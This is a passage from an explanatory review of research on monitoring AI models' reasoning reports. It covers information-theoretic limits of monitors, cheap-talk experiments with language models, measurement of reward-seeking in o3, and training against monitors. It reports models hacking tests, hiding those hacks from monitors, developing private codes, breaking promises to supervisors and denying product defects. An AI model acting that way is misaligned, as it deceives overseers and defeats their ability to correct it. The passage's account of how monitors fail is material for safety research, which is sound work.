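The left side is what the report reveals about the output as a whole. The first term on the right is what it reveals about the monitored property, and the second is everything else it reveals about the output. Neither term can be negative, so a report must carry information about the output to carry any about the property. That isn't sufficient, because all of the information may be in the second term. Suppose the agent's code uses one of two libraries, each half the time, whether or not it hacks, and the report only names the library. The report carries 0.69 nats about the output, more than the 0.61 needed to determine whether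 the run is a hack, but the monitor learns nothing about hacking.

This weakens the argument from necessary reasoning. If a model cannot finish a task without writing out its steps, those steps must carry information about the output, but the split does not guarantee that any of that information concerns the property the monitor is looking for. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) also points out that a monitor can read a trace the model needed and still see the wrong derivation.

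Anwar and colleagues propose training a model by rewarding it for the information its reports carry about its outputs, which requires no labels for hacks. They prove that if this training only adds text to a report, an ideal monitor can predict every property of the output at least as well as before, and at least one property better. The proof doesn't identify which property becomes easier to predict, and real training can also delete text. For these reasons, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning to Be Monitored* that the reward can also encourage information unrelated to the monitored property.

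The necessity claim holds only if the monitored property can be determined from the prompt and output, which is not true of a motive. A model might produce the same faulty code in two runs, to rig the tests in one and by mistake in the other. A report could distinguish the two runs without giving any information about what the code will be. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not cover monitoring of the reasoning process itself.

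It is also hard to measure how well a monitor identifies what caused a model's behavior. Researchers often add a hint to the prompt and check whether the monitor notices its influence, but the model might have behaved the same way without the hint. Suppose a hint raises the share of hacked runs from 20% to 50%, and the monitor reports the hint's influence in 60 of every 100 hacks. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 100. If it caused exactly 60, the monitor may have caught all of them, or it may have flagged the other 40 and caught only 20 of the 60. Fu and colleagues prove that the share of hint-caused hacks the monitor caught could be anywhere from a third to all, and that more runs would not narrow this range. The usual measure of monitorability in such tests takes the upper end.

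### What a real monitor misses

An ideal monitor works in two steps. It uses the report to predict which outputs the model might produce and how likely each one is, and then judges each possible output. A real monitor can go wrong at either step. Anwar and colleagues call the first error the *information gap* and the second the *elicitation error*. They measure both as divergences from the ideal, and prove that the monitor loses at most

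√(2(information gap + elicitation error))

in accuracy. Suppose the agent writes "handle these the usual way" before hardcoding the expected answers. A monitor that expects ordinary code from this has an information gap. A monitor that correctly expects hardcoded answers, but accepts them as legitimate special cases, has an elicitation error.

Small misreadings can sharply raise a monitor's expected loss. Suppose the agent confesses 80% of its hacks, but writes half of those confessions in a shorthand that looks to the monitor like ordinary planning. The monitor then recognizes confessions for only 40% of hacks, and its accuracy falls from 94% to 82%. If it trusts silence as much as it would without the shorthand, it approves 18 hacks in every 100 runs. Its expected loss is then 1.02, compared with 0.54 if it understood every confession and 1 if it reviewed every run.

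A developer can shrink the information gap by training the monitor on samples of the agent's own reports and outputs, and can shrink the elicitation error by using a more capable monitor, giving it more time or instructing it better. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be larger for current models, because these models are poor at hiding meaning in innocent-looking text. They note that many known failures are elicitation errors, such as when monitors accept a misleading excuse or obey instructions planted in the text they read.

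If a model develops a private code, the best reader may be the model itself. A copy of the agent predicts the agent's outputs perfectly, so its information gap is zero. But the copy may also share the agent's aims, and the theorem does not constrain its elicitation error. A developer could use the copy only for prediction, restarting the agent several times from its finished report and having a different model judge the resulting programs.

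Anwar and colleagues also prove that if the property depends only on the output, an ideal monitor that reads the output always does at least as well as one that reads the report. The output reader's advantage is largest when the report leaves important choices open. For example, a report may describe a correct recursive algorithm, while a detail chosen later determines whether the program crashes. Yet OpenAI found that monitors catch far more misbehavior when they can read the reasoning than when they see only actions and outputs.

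The likely explanation is that real readers have limited abilities. *Usable information* counts only what a given class of readers can extract. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates this with encryption, where decrypting a text increases the information a model can use even though the encrypted version already contained all of it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to representations inside a network, which may contain a lot of information about a fact in a form that a simple predictor cannot use. A rigged test is hard to find in 2,000 lines of code, but one sentence in the report can point to it. Anwar and colleagues prove that a report monitor beats an output monitor if the report's advantage in usable information is larger than the two monitors' combined shortcomings.

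### The report as a by-product

None of these limits depends on why a report leaves something out. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from much of the same group, explains omissions without assuming that the model is acting strategically. It compares the chain of thought to the activations inside the network, as Korbak and colleagues do. The chain of thought is a by-product of learning to earn reward, and the monitor reuses it for a different task. Machine-learning researchers call such reuse *transfer*, and its results are often uneven. In a study of 26 visual tasks that the paper cites, representations learned for one task were far more useful for some of the other tasks than for the rest. On this account, monitoring succeeds when solving the task happens to preserve the information the monitor needs, in a form it can read.

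An agent that reports its reasoning strategically should leave out whatever would jeopardize approval, but it has no reason to drop harmless details. If the reports are instead a by-product of doing the task, they should lose whatever the task doesn't require, incriminating or not. The by-product view therefore predicts that if a developer rewards shorter reasoning, reports will lose information about both hacks and harmless choices, even if the agent has nothing to gain from a false approval. A strategic agent might also start confessing if it learned during deployment that reviews no longer had consequences for it, whereas by-product reports would stay much the same until further training changed them.

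Both views predict that a model will stop giving honest reports when training rewards it for passing the monitor, because fooling the monitor is then part of the task, so that result cannot separate them. Cases with no monitor are more informative. Anwar and colleagues observed obfuscation when there was no monitor to fool, which fits the by-product view better. So does *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which finds that correct answers to grade-school math problems often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, although nothing in the setup rewards concealment. But the same paper cites an experiment that looks more like strategy, in which models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehavior out of the trace. A model's reasoning could plausibly begin as a by-product and become strategic as the model learns who reads it.

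The by-product view makes the remedy look easier, because a developer can train for informative reports directly without changing the agent's goals. *Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes two ways this can work. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before but its reasoning exposes the strategy. In *replacement*, both its reasoning and its behavior change, for instance because it now solves the task honestly. Replacement can make the information measure misleading, because the measure can fall when the agent hacks less. If the agent hacked in only 3% of runs, even a perfect report could carry no more than 0.13 nats about hacking, whereas reports from an agent that hacks in 30% of runs and confesses in half of those carry 0.21 nats.

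### What no reader can recover

Better monitors can close the gap between the usable and total information in a report, but they cannot extract more than the total. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, under which nothing computed from a text can contain more information about the world than the text does. Translating a report, summarizing it or passing it to a stronger model therefore cannot add to what the report reveals. If honest runs and silent hacks produce identical reports, no monitor can use those reports to distinguish them.

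*The Compliance Gap* builds a stronger claim on this inequality, that no human or AI, present or future, can detect from text alone whether a model followed the procedure it promised. The proof subtracts the best text-based prediction of the model's behavior from the behavior itself, and shows that no reader of the text can recover the remainder. This result is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't limit how good the prediction is. In the coding example with an 80% confession rate, a monitor can reach 94% accuracy from the text.

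The proof also assumes that the remainder is statistically independent of the text, which is a very strong assumption for yes-or-no behavior. In the coding example, the remainder is zero after a confession, because the prediction is certain and correct, but it is sometimes large after silence, so it depends on the text. The two can be independent only if the text settles the matter every time or leaves the same chance of a hack after every report. The theorem therefore matters only where the text was already uninformative.

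The paper's evidence doesn't show that its texts were uninformative. Nine people read the text of 29 sessions without seeing the tool logs, and their majority verdict was wrong on all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Readers who assumed that models never comply would have made the same errors. AI judges averaged between 40% and 53% accuracy on the same sessions, and the best reached 60%. The paper compares these scores with 33% for random guessing among three labels, but a judge that called every session compliant would have scored 52%.

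The practical advice still holds despite these objections, because the inequality restricts only readers who see nothing but the text. A log of the agent's tool calls is a separate source of information, and the paper mentions a small classifier that used such logs to identify compliance correctly in 98.3% of 288 held-out sessions.

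## Experiments with models as strategic senders

In the Crawford–Sobel game, a sender with a bias of 0.12 can credibly tell the reader only whether the true figure is above or below 0.26. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender, and their messages revealed far more than this. It is hard to tell whether the models were being honest or playing the game badly.

### Eight models in the Crawford–Sobel game

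Each prompt gave the model the true figure to six decimal places, its bias and its payoff rule, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. For the four positive biases, the most informative equilibrium has seven, four, three and two cells, respectively. One version of the prompt was neutral, one told the model to maximize its own payoff, and one told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

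The researchers registered this design in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. They used the same 200 figures for every combination of model, bias and prompt, which took 12,000 calls. They later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and further tests, for a total of 39,569 calls.

The receiver was a statistical rule that the researchers fitted to some of a model's messages, paired with the true figures, and then used to estimate the figures behind the rest. They measured informativeness by normalized mutual information, which is 1 if the messages always identify which twentieth of the scale the figure is in and 0 if they reveal nothing.

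| Bias | Informativeness, best equilibrium | Informativeness, language models | Reader's loss, best equilibrium | Reader's loss from believing "truth plus bias" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.035 | 0.014 |

The models' averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls. Informativeness fell as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but stayed 1.8 to 4.5 times as high as in the most informative equilibrium.

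The models typically reported the true figure plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A third of the prompts stressed honesty, so the models must have added the bias under those prompts too. Their messages were almost equally informative whether the prompt told them to maximize their payoff or to be honest.

A reader that knows the bias can subtract it, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. But a constant offset is as easy to remove at 0.12 as at 0.01, so adding the bias every time doesn't explain why informativeness fell. Informativeness would fall in this way if models added the bias only some of the time. Capping inflated figures at 1 would also reduce informativeness, but too little to explain the decline alone.

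### Honest, naive or well calibrated

The prompts did not explain how the receiver would interpret the message. If the receiver believed whatever number it read, a sender could get exactly the action it wanted by announcing the truth plus the bias, so the models' strategy is what a selfish sender would choose with a trusting receiver. The paper's title calls such advisors "truthful", which describes what a receiver can learn from their messages better than it describes the messages themselves, since these were mostly false whenever the bias was positive.

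Even a trusting reader would do better with these models than a fully rational reader does in the best equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, the reader's average loss is 0.014 from believing a number inflated by a single round of exaggeration, compared with 0.035 from the strategically vague messages in the equilibrium.

The researchers fitted the actual receiver to each model's messages, so it was not trusting. This makes the experiment closer to Bayesian persuasion than to cheap talk, because the receiver in effect knows the sender's rule and interprets each message accordingly. The sender's expected loss is *b*² plus the receiver's expected loss, so a committed sender would do best to reveal everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues make a similar point when they call the equilibrium partition a "payoff trap" against a statistical receiver.

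Full revelation fails in cheap talk because the sender can respond to the reader's correction. If the reader subtracts 0.12, the sender gains by adding 0.24, and once the reader subtracts 0.24, the sender gains by adding even more. A model that plays once and is never shown the outcome cannot discover this. The models in the experiment exaggerated by only one step.

### A hint about the equilibrium

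In a further test, the researchers told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four did so in at most 0.5% of theirs. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium to six decimal places in 80% of its messages.

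Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can play the equilibrium but are not inclined to. Misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't seem to explain their behavior. When asked which action each side would want, these models answered correctly in 41 of 45 tests, yet none of them adopted the equilibrium without the hint.

The models may have remembered the formula for the interval boundaries, which is standard and probably in their training data. As a control, the researchers told the models there were two more intervals than the correct number. No equilibrium has that many. In 9% to 35% of its messages, Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. No other model did this in more than 2% of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly used the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9", so its success with the correct hint could have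 come from working out the equilibrium or from applying a known formula to whatever number it received.

The evidence about what the models are inclined to do is even weaker. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, because the receiver could no longer identify the exact figure, so a sender that cared only about its payoff would also have avoided the equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show what these models would do when vague messages would reduce the sender's loss.

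### A receiver that misread the messages

The first analysis of the hint experiment gave nearly the opposite result. The receiver took the first number in each message and converted it to an estimate with a single linear formula, which worked as long as the messages were bare numbers. After the hint, though, a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another, and the receiver treated 7 and 0.51 as points on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, this analysis gave GPT-5.5 an informativeness score of 0.17 and counted only two intervals, although the model was stating the seven-interval equilibrium almost perfectly. Decoding each kind of message separately raised the score to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53.

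The researchers found the error by looking at the raw messages. They then added a check with no fitted receiver, which searches each message for an interval and compares it with the true boundaries. Their earlier safeguard, confirming that the receiver could read the honest reports models send when they have no bias, could not have caught this error because the hint experiment used only positive biases.

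They found two other faults of this kind. A receiver that relied only on text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, couldn't recover the value of a numeral, so nearly complete revelation looked like babbling. The original formula for counting intervals penalized extra intervals so heavily that it could never find more than two. In all three cases, informative messages looked uninformative because the method of reading them was poor, which is the gap between total and usable information in practice. Before concluding that a model's reports have become useless, a developer should check whether the monitor can still interpret them.

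### Senders that learn from their payoffs

In these experiments, the prompt described a payoff, but the model was not rewarded for the receiver's action. Its habits came from earlier training, which may have favored following instructions or stating numbers accurately. The experiments therefore show how models play a sender when a prompt describes the role. Training that rewards misleading reports could produce different behavior.

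Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained both sides of the game from scratch. Their sender and receiver were simple reinforcement learners with no knowledge of language. The true figure took one of six values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the sender had six messages with no initial meaning. In 1,000 simulations at each level of bias, play nearly always settled close to an equilibrium. The learners babbled only when no informative equilibrium existed.

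For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Below 0.1, complete honesty is an equilibrium in this game because the possible figures are 0.2 apart, but the learners were completely honest only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they had dropped to a less informative equilibrium. They revealed no more than the theory allows and sometimes less, whereas the language models revealed more. The receiver also had to learn, and when low figures were more likely than high ones, it did worse than if it had ignored the messages. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this.

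In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, a biased sender's language never settled. The sender typically used one message for all figures above some threshold. Below it, the messages stayed close to full revelation, but the sender kept switching to the message it had used for the next figure up, and the receiver kept adjusting. A single round cuts this cycle of exaggeration and correction short. Both sides did better than in the best equilibrium, though a monitor that developers update only occasionally might not keep up with the changing messages.

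Human senders in laboratory experiments behave more like the language models than like these learners. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Cai and Wang in which senders revealed less as their bias grew, but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, list several later studies with similar results. They also report that human receivers sometimes trust biased messages too much and sometimes discount them too heavily.

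One explanation for the human results is that people think only a few steps ahead. A sender who expects to be believed would exaggerate once and stop, as the language models did. The models may have picked up this habit from human writing, but following instructions could produce the same messages. Either way, their candor in an unfamiliar game is weak evidence of how candid they would be on tasks where training has rewarded them many thousands of times.

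### Whose preferences a trained model follows

Reinforcement learning may give a model the more lasting aim of scoring well with whatever grades its work. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested OpenAI's o3 for this aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a scoring program in training or a monitor in deployment.

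When a grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please the grader is hard to identify, because it behaves the same way as one that aims to please users. Describing a conflict between the grader and users in the prompt doesn't work well, since models may recognize it as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

The researchers instead changed what the model had learned. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles, training manuals and company memos, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of them. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers could then tell whose preferences the model followed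 by comparing how often each copy wrote comprehensions. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

The contrast between the two parties is essential. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the study, describes an earlier version in which the documents covered only one party. There, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started writing them. A model that wanted to please users could also infer their preferences from the grader's. Contrasting the two parties removes this ambiguity.

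The researchers applied the method to several stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations and three points of style, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law at later stages. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed much less. Better absorption of the documents at later stages is therefore unlikely to explain the trend alone.

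The results on honesty are more worrying. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. A late stage of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. When the documents instead described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early stage broke the promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. The late stage already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the main effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

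The method also passed two checks on models with known tendencies. It identified which party each of three specially trained models had learned to please, at least on short Python tasks. When Redwood Research trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit flaws in its tests, the gap in the grader's favor on list comprehensions grew from 33 to 86 percentage points. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned the same habit less strongly.

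A course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not reproduce the trend. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 result may therefore depend on the amount or kind of reinforcement learning, but two models are too few to tell. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested.

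The study measures what the model acts on (the sender's incentive, in the theory's terms), not how accurate its reports are. In the promise test, o3 often wrote in its chain of thought that it was choosing what the grader rewards. A model can follow the grader and still reveal that it is doing so, at least until it believes that the grader also rewards a clean report. It would then have the same motive as the coding agent that wants approval on every run.

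Reward-seeking can also help the monitor, because audits deter lying only if the sender responds to penalties. The Trader in Bańka and Chudziak's simulation didn't seem to follow its stated payoffs, but the late stage of o3 responded strongly to what it had learned about its grader. A developer could probably make such a model more honest by convincing it that the grader checks for honesty, but that honesty might not last once the model concluded that nobody was checking.

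### How such traits spread

A model can become more reward-seeking even if no developer intends to reward the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average over one generation as the trait's covariance with reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. During training, reward takes the place of reproductive success.

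Suppose that in 20% of its runs, a coding agent thinks about what the grader will check. It earns the reward in 70% of those runs and in 50% of the others. If each run were copied in proportion to its reward, the share of runs with such thinking would rise from 20% to 26% in one round and pass 50% after five. The arithmetic is the same whether the thinking causes the success or tends to occur in runs that succeed for another reason. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the reward function fixed and varied a trait's initial frequency and its correlation with the rewarded quality. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

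The trait's starting frequency also matters. If the agent thought about the grader in only 1% of runs, the share would take 14 rounds to pass half. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, forecasts such changes with a similar equation, which combines how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning with how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single training run, the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

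In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues propose a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They hope it will give researchers a shared basis for testing what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about misaligned traits.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help on almost any task. Returning the answer that a test checks for helps only on tasks with that kind of test. In the model, with enough diversity, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

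The same reasoning applies to leaving a hack out of a report. If a model reported every hack when training began, the reward would have no unreported hacks to reinforce. Unreported hacks could become more common only after chance variation or training on other tasks had produced some.

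## Training with a monitor in the loop

Anwar and colleagues report that a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues found that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can leave misbehavior in place while making it harder to detect. They wanted to know whether a further reward could prevent this. To encourage unreported hacks, they planted a flaw in each of three training environments and rewarded models for getting past a monitor. In two of the environments, they also showed models how to exploit the flaw or gave them hints.

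### Three environments with planted hacks

In the first environment, the model writes short Python programs. It earns the task reward by passing two visible tests, while a third stays hidden. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden one counts as a hack. In the second, the model answers hard mathematics questions, and the grader accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. In the third, the model translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It earns the reward if the translation compiles, even if the translation preserves nothing of the original statement.

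The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, small by current standards. The monitor, a model of the same size, received the prompt and the report but not the output, and classified the run as a hack or clean. Anwar and colleagues trained one group of models on the task reward alone. They also rewarded a second group when the monitor classified the run as clean, and gave a third group an additional reward for the mutual information between report and output.

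| Environment | Rewards | Hacking rate | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of approving every run | Coverage (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task | 96% | 92% | 4% | 0.8 |
| Python | Task, monitor | 72% | 28% | 28% | 1.7 |
| Python | Task, monitor, information | 12% | 89% | 88% | 2.6 |
| Mathematics | Task | 99% | 32% | 1% | 2.1 |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor | 97% | 6% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Mathematics | Task, monitor, information | 1% | 94% | 99% | 3.3 |
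| Lean | Task | 85% | 16% | 15% | 1.0 |
| Lean | Task, monitor | 98% | 1% | 2% | 1.0 |
| Lean | Task, monitor, information | 26% | 51% | 74% | 2.5 |

When training used only the task reward, nearly all the Python programs became hacks, but the reports still revealed most of them. In mathematics and Lean, the monitor missed most hacks even though it had no influence on the reward. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the reports in these two environments lost information without any pressure to do so.

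The evidence for this is better in mathematics. The estimated mutual information there ended at −0.12 nats, compared with −0.01 when training rewarded only correct answers. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the estimate is rough.) In Lean, it ended at 0.019 under either reward, but a repeat with a larger model, Gemma-4-12B, showed a modest decline, from 0.031 to 0.025.

In all three environments, rewarding the model for the monitor's approval left the monitor about as accurate as one that approves everything. In Python, hacking declined for roughly the first 400 training steps, then returned once the model learned to get past the monitor. The theory predicts this when a monitor doesn't adapt. Using the losses from the coding example, relying on the monitor in mathematics would lose more than 4.5 per run, compared with 1 for reviewing every run.

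Anwar and colleagues write that this pressure reduced mutual information further in all three environments. In their final figures, the Qwen models show a further reduction only in mathematics, although the estimate for Gemma in Lean fell to 0.003.

A better monitor sometimes led to honest work instead. When the monitor was a Llama model with detailed instructions about the planted flaw, hacking stayed low in two of the three mathematics training runs. In the third, nearly every answer became a hack and the monitor's accuracy collapsed.

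Another language model assigned the coverage scores by rating how fully each report gave the reasoning behind the output. In mathematics, coverage rose from 2.1 to 3.3 under monitor pressure, while the monitor's accuracy fell to 6%. A high coverage score is therefore poor evidence that a report is honest.

### How the information reward works

The training method already samples 16 responses to each prompt, each with a report and an output. To score an output, the algorithm computes the probability the model assigns to it after each of the 16 reports, including the report it came with. The score is the logarithm of the probability after that report, minus the logarithm of the average probability over all 16. The algorithm then divides the score by the output's length, multiplies it by a constant and caps the result.

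Suppose there are four reports, and a program has probability 0.8 after its own report and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the score before these adjustments is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the model had written the same vague plan in all four runs, the program would be equally probable after each report and would score zero.

Before the adjustments, the average score is at most the true mutual information. But the score rewards variety among the runs as well as openness in the reports. If all 16 runs produced the same hack, each would score zero no matter how openly its report described the hack, because the program would be just as probable given any other run's report as given its own.

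Adding this reward cut hacking to 12% in Python, 1% in mathematics and 26% in Lean. There is much weaker evidence that the monitor could catch the remaining hacks. In Python, it was only about one percentage point more accurate than a monitor that approves everything, and in mathematics and Lean it was less accurate. Its high accuracy in Python and mathematics is therefore mostly due to hacks being rare.

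The sizes of the rewards in Python help explain why hacking declined. Passing the visible tests earns 1, the monitor's verdict adds or subtracts 1, and the information reward adds at most 0.5. A confessed hack therefore earns at most 0.5, a silent one about 2, and an honest program that passes with an informative report up to 2.5. The information reward can make honest work earn more on average than a silent hack if the honest programs pass more than half the time, but a confessed hack still earns less than a silent one.

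The same arithmetic doesn't explain the result in mathematics. The information reward there adds at most 0.1, and models trained only for correct answers solve about a quarter of the questions. If the other rewards are the same size as in Python, silent hacking should earn more reward, yet hacking never became established. Training reinforces the better runs among those it samples, so it may settle on a behavior before finding the one with the highest reward.

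For comparison, Anwar and colleagues also rewarded reports that led the monitor to the correct verdict. This reward requires knowing which runs are hacks. It reduced hacking to 5%, 1% and 6%, so the information reward was nearly as effective in mathematics but much less effective in Lean.

Training with the information reward also produced fewer correct results than rewarding the real goal directly. The share of correct runs was 71% rather than 78% in Python, 19% rather than 24% in mathematics, and 23% rather than 34% in Lean. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found a similar conflict with a different reward. Training Qwen3-14B for both faithful reasoning and correct answers improved faithfulness but not correctness.

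### Telling models how the reward works

A model that understood the information reward might raise its score without making its reports more useful, for instance by repeating its answer in the report. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions with three prompts. The first was ordinary. In the second, they told the model that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and in the third they described how the reward is calculated and how to exploit it.

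The share of reports that stated the answer at least twice did rise, from 4% with the ordinary prompt to 55% with the general hint and 26% with the full description. With the full description but no information reward, it was 2%. The repetition had little effect on the information estimate, which was 0.051 with the ordinary prompt, 0.064 with the hint and 0.058 with the full description. Repeating an answer adds little to the reward when the other reports lead to the same answer.

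A judge model found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of runs. The small change in the information estimate is more reassuring than this figure, because the judge looked for signs of intent and would miss a model that exploited the reward without writing about it.

Copying also appeared in the Lean experiment, where 53% of reports contained the entire output, compared with none when training rewarded faithful translations. The copies seem to have been drafts, which the model sometimes corrected before answering. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy stayed at about 51%.

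### Private codes

The information reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a report that only the model can use can score as well as one that anyone can read. To test whether training could produce such private codes, Anwar and colleagues gave small models simple equations to solve. They rewarded the models both for answering correctly and for leading the monitor to expect wrong answers.

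Without the information reward, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to make the monitor reject nearly all its reports, and still solved about 60% of the equations. With the reward, results varied across five training runs. In one, the model stopped misleading the monitor and solved nearly every equation with readable reasoning. In three, it partly misled the monitor. In the fifth, the monitor could no longer follow the reports at all and the model became much worse at solving the equations, even though this run had by far the highest information estimate.

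The results for a 7-billion-parameter model depended on the monitor's instructions. The monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of reports under one set of instructions after the information reward was added, but its accuracy recovered almost completely under another set.

Small models therefore seem to be bad at private codes, but stronger models could be better at them. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the reward from another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's. A code the monitor couldn't read would then earn little, but they leave this idea for later work.

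### Repairing reports

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues apply the information reward in a separate stage of training, to models whose reports have already become less informative. This stage uses no task reward and no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

The algorithm treats all scores in the top quarter of each group as equal. Reports that are already informative therefore earn no extra reward for becoming more so, and training concentrates on the least informative reports. In tests on models with shortened reasoning, this worked better than rewarding the average.

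The other change limits how far training can alter what a report means. Suppose a model started writing "handle these the usual way" whenever it was about to hardcode the expected answers. The model would then write different programs after this phrase than it did before, and the algorithm penalizes such differences. The model can still write different reports, as long as each report leads to roughly the outputs it would have led to at the start. This discourages new private codes, but it would also preserve any private code the model already had.

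Anwar and colleagues tried this on a Python model that had learned to get past its monitor. They trained three copies with only the information reward and five with both the reward and the limit.

| Model | Hacking rate | Correct programs | Hacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
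| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the limit, the monitor detected more hacks but also flagged a fifth of the other runs, and most programs were wrong. With the limit, detection rose from 1.4% to 37.4% with few false alarms. But the two rates are for different sets of hacks, because most of the original hacks had disappeared. The remaining ones may have been easier to detect from the start.

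The improvement in detection also helps the monitor less than it appears to. Before the repair, with the costs from the coding example, the monitor would have to review every run, at a cost of 1. After the repair, if we take the averages with the limit at face value, a run the monitor doesn't flag has about a 19% chance of being a hack. This is just below the 20% threshold, so the monitor can approve such runs, and its expected cost falls to about 0.96. The developer gains more from the additional correct programs than from the better reports.

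### Revelation and replacement

The repaired model might be easier to monitor because its reports now describe its hacks (revelation) or because it now works honestly instead of hacking (replacement). To see which had happened in Python, Anwar and colleagues had each model write programs from its own reports and from the other's. The original model solved 12.0% of tasks from its own reports and 47.6% from the repaired model's. The repaired model solved 48.2% from its own reports and 10.8% from the original model's. Almost all of the gain in correct programs therefore came from the new reports. The original model could already write correct programs after suitable reasoning, and the repair made such reasoning more common.

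Anwar and colleagues suspect that this route was open because the earlier training had punished open hacking but left the model able to do the task honestly. If so, the same method might have a different effect on a model that cannot do the task honestly, because its reports could improve only through revelation.

Replacement can help a monitor more than revelation does. If the agent in the coding example starts confessing 80% of its hacks, the monitor's loss falls from 1 to 0.54. If the agent instead hacks in only 6% of runs and never confesses, the monitor can approve everything at a loss of 0.30, but the agent's reports are no more honest than before. A decline in hacking therefore does not show that the model would report the hacks it still commits.

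A customer-support experiment gives better evidence of revelation. Training on synthetic documents had taught gpt-oss-120b to deny known product defects, and its reasoning showed little sign of this. After the repair, denials fell from 56% of the cases with a defect to 25%, though this varied considerably between training runs. The monitor detected 39.5% of the denials before the repair and 93.1% after it. To check that the rise in detection wasn't due to easier cases, Anwar and colleagues looked only at scenarios that produced denials both before and after the repair. Detection in those scenarios rose almost as much, from 38.6% to 92.6%.

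### Recovery after shortened reasoning

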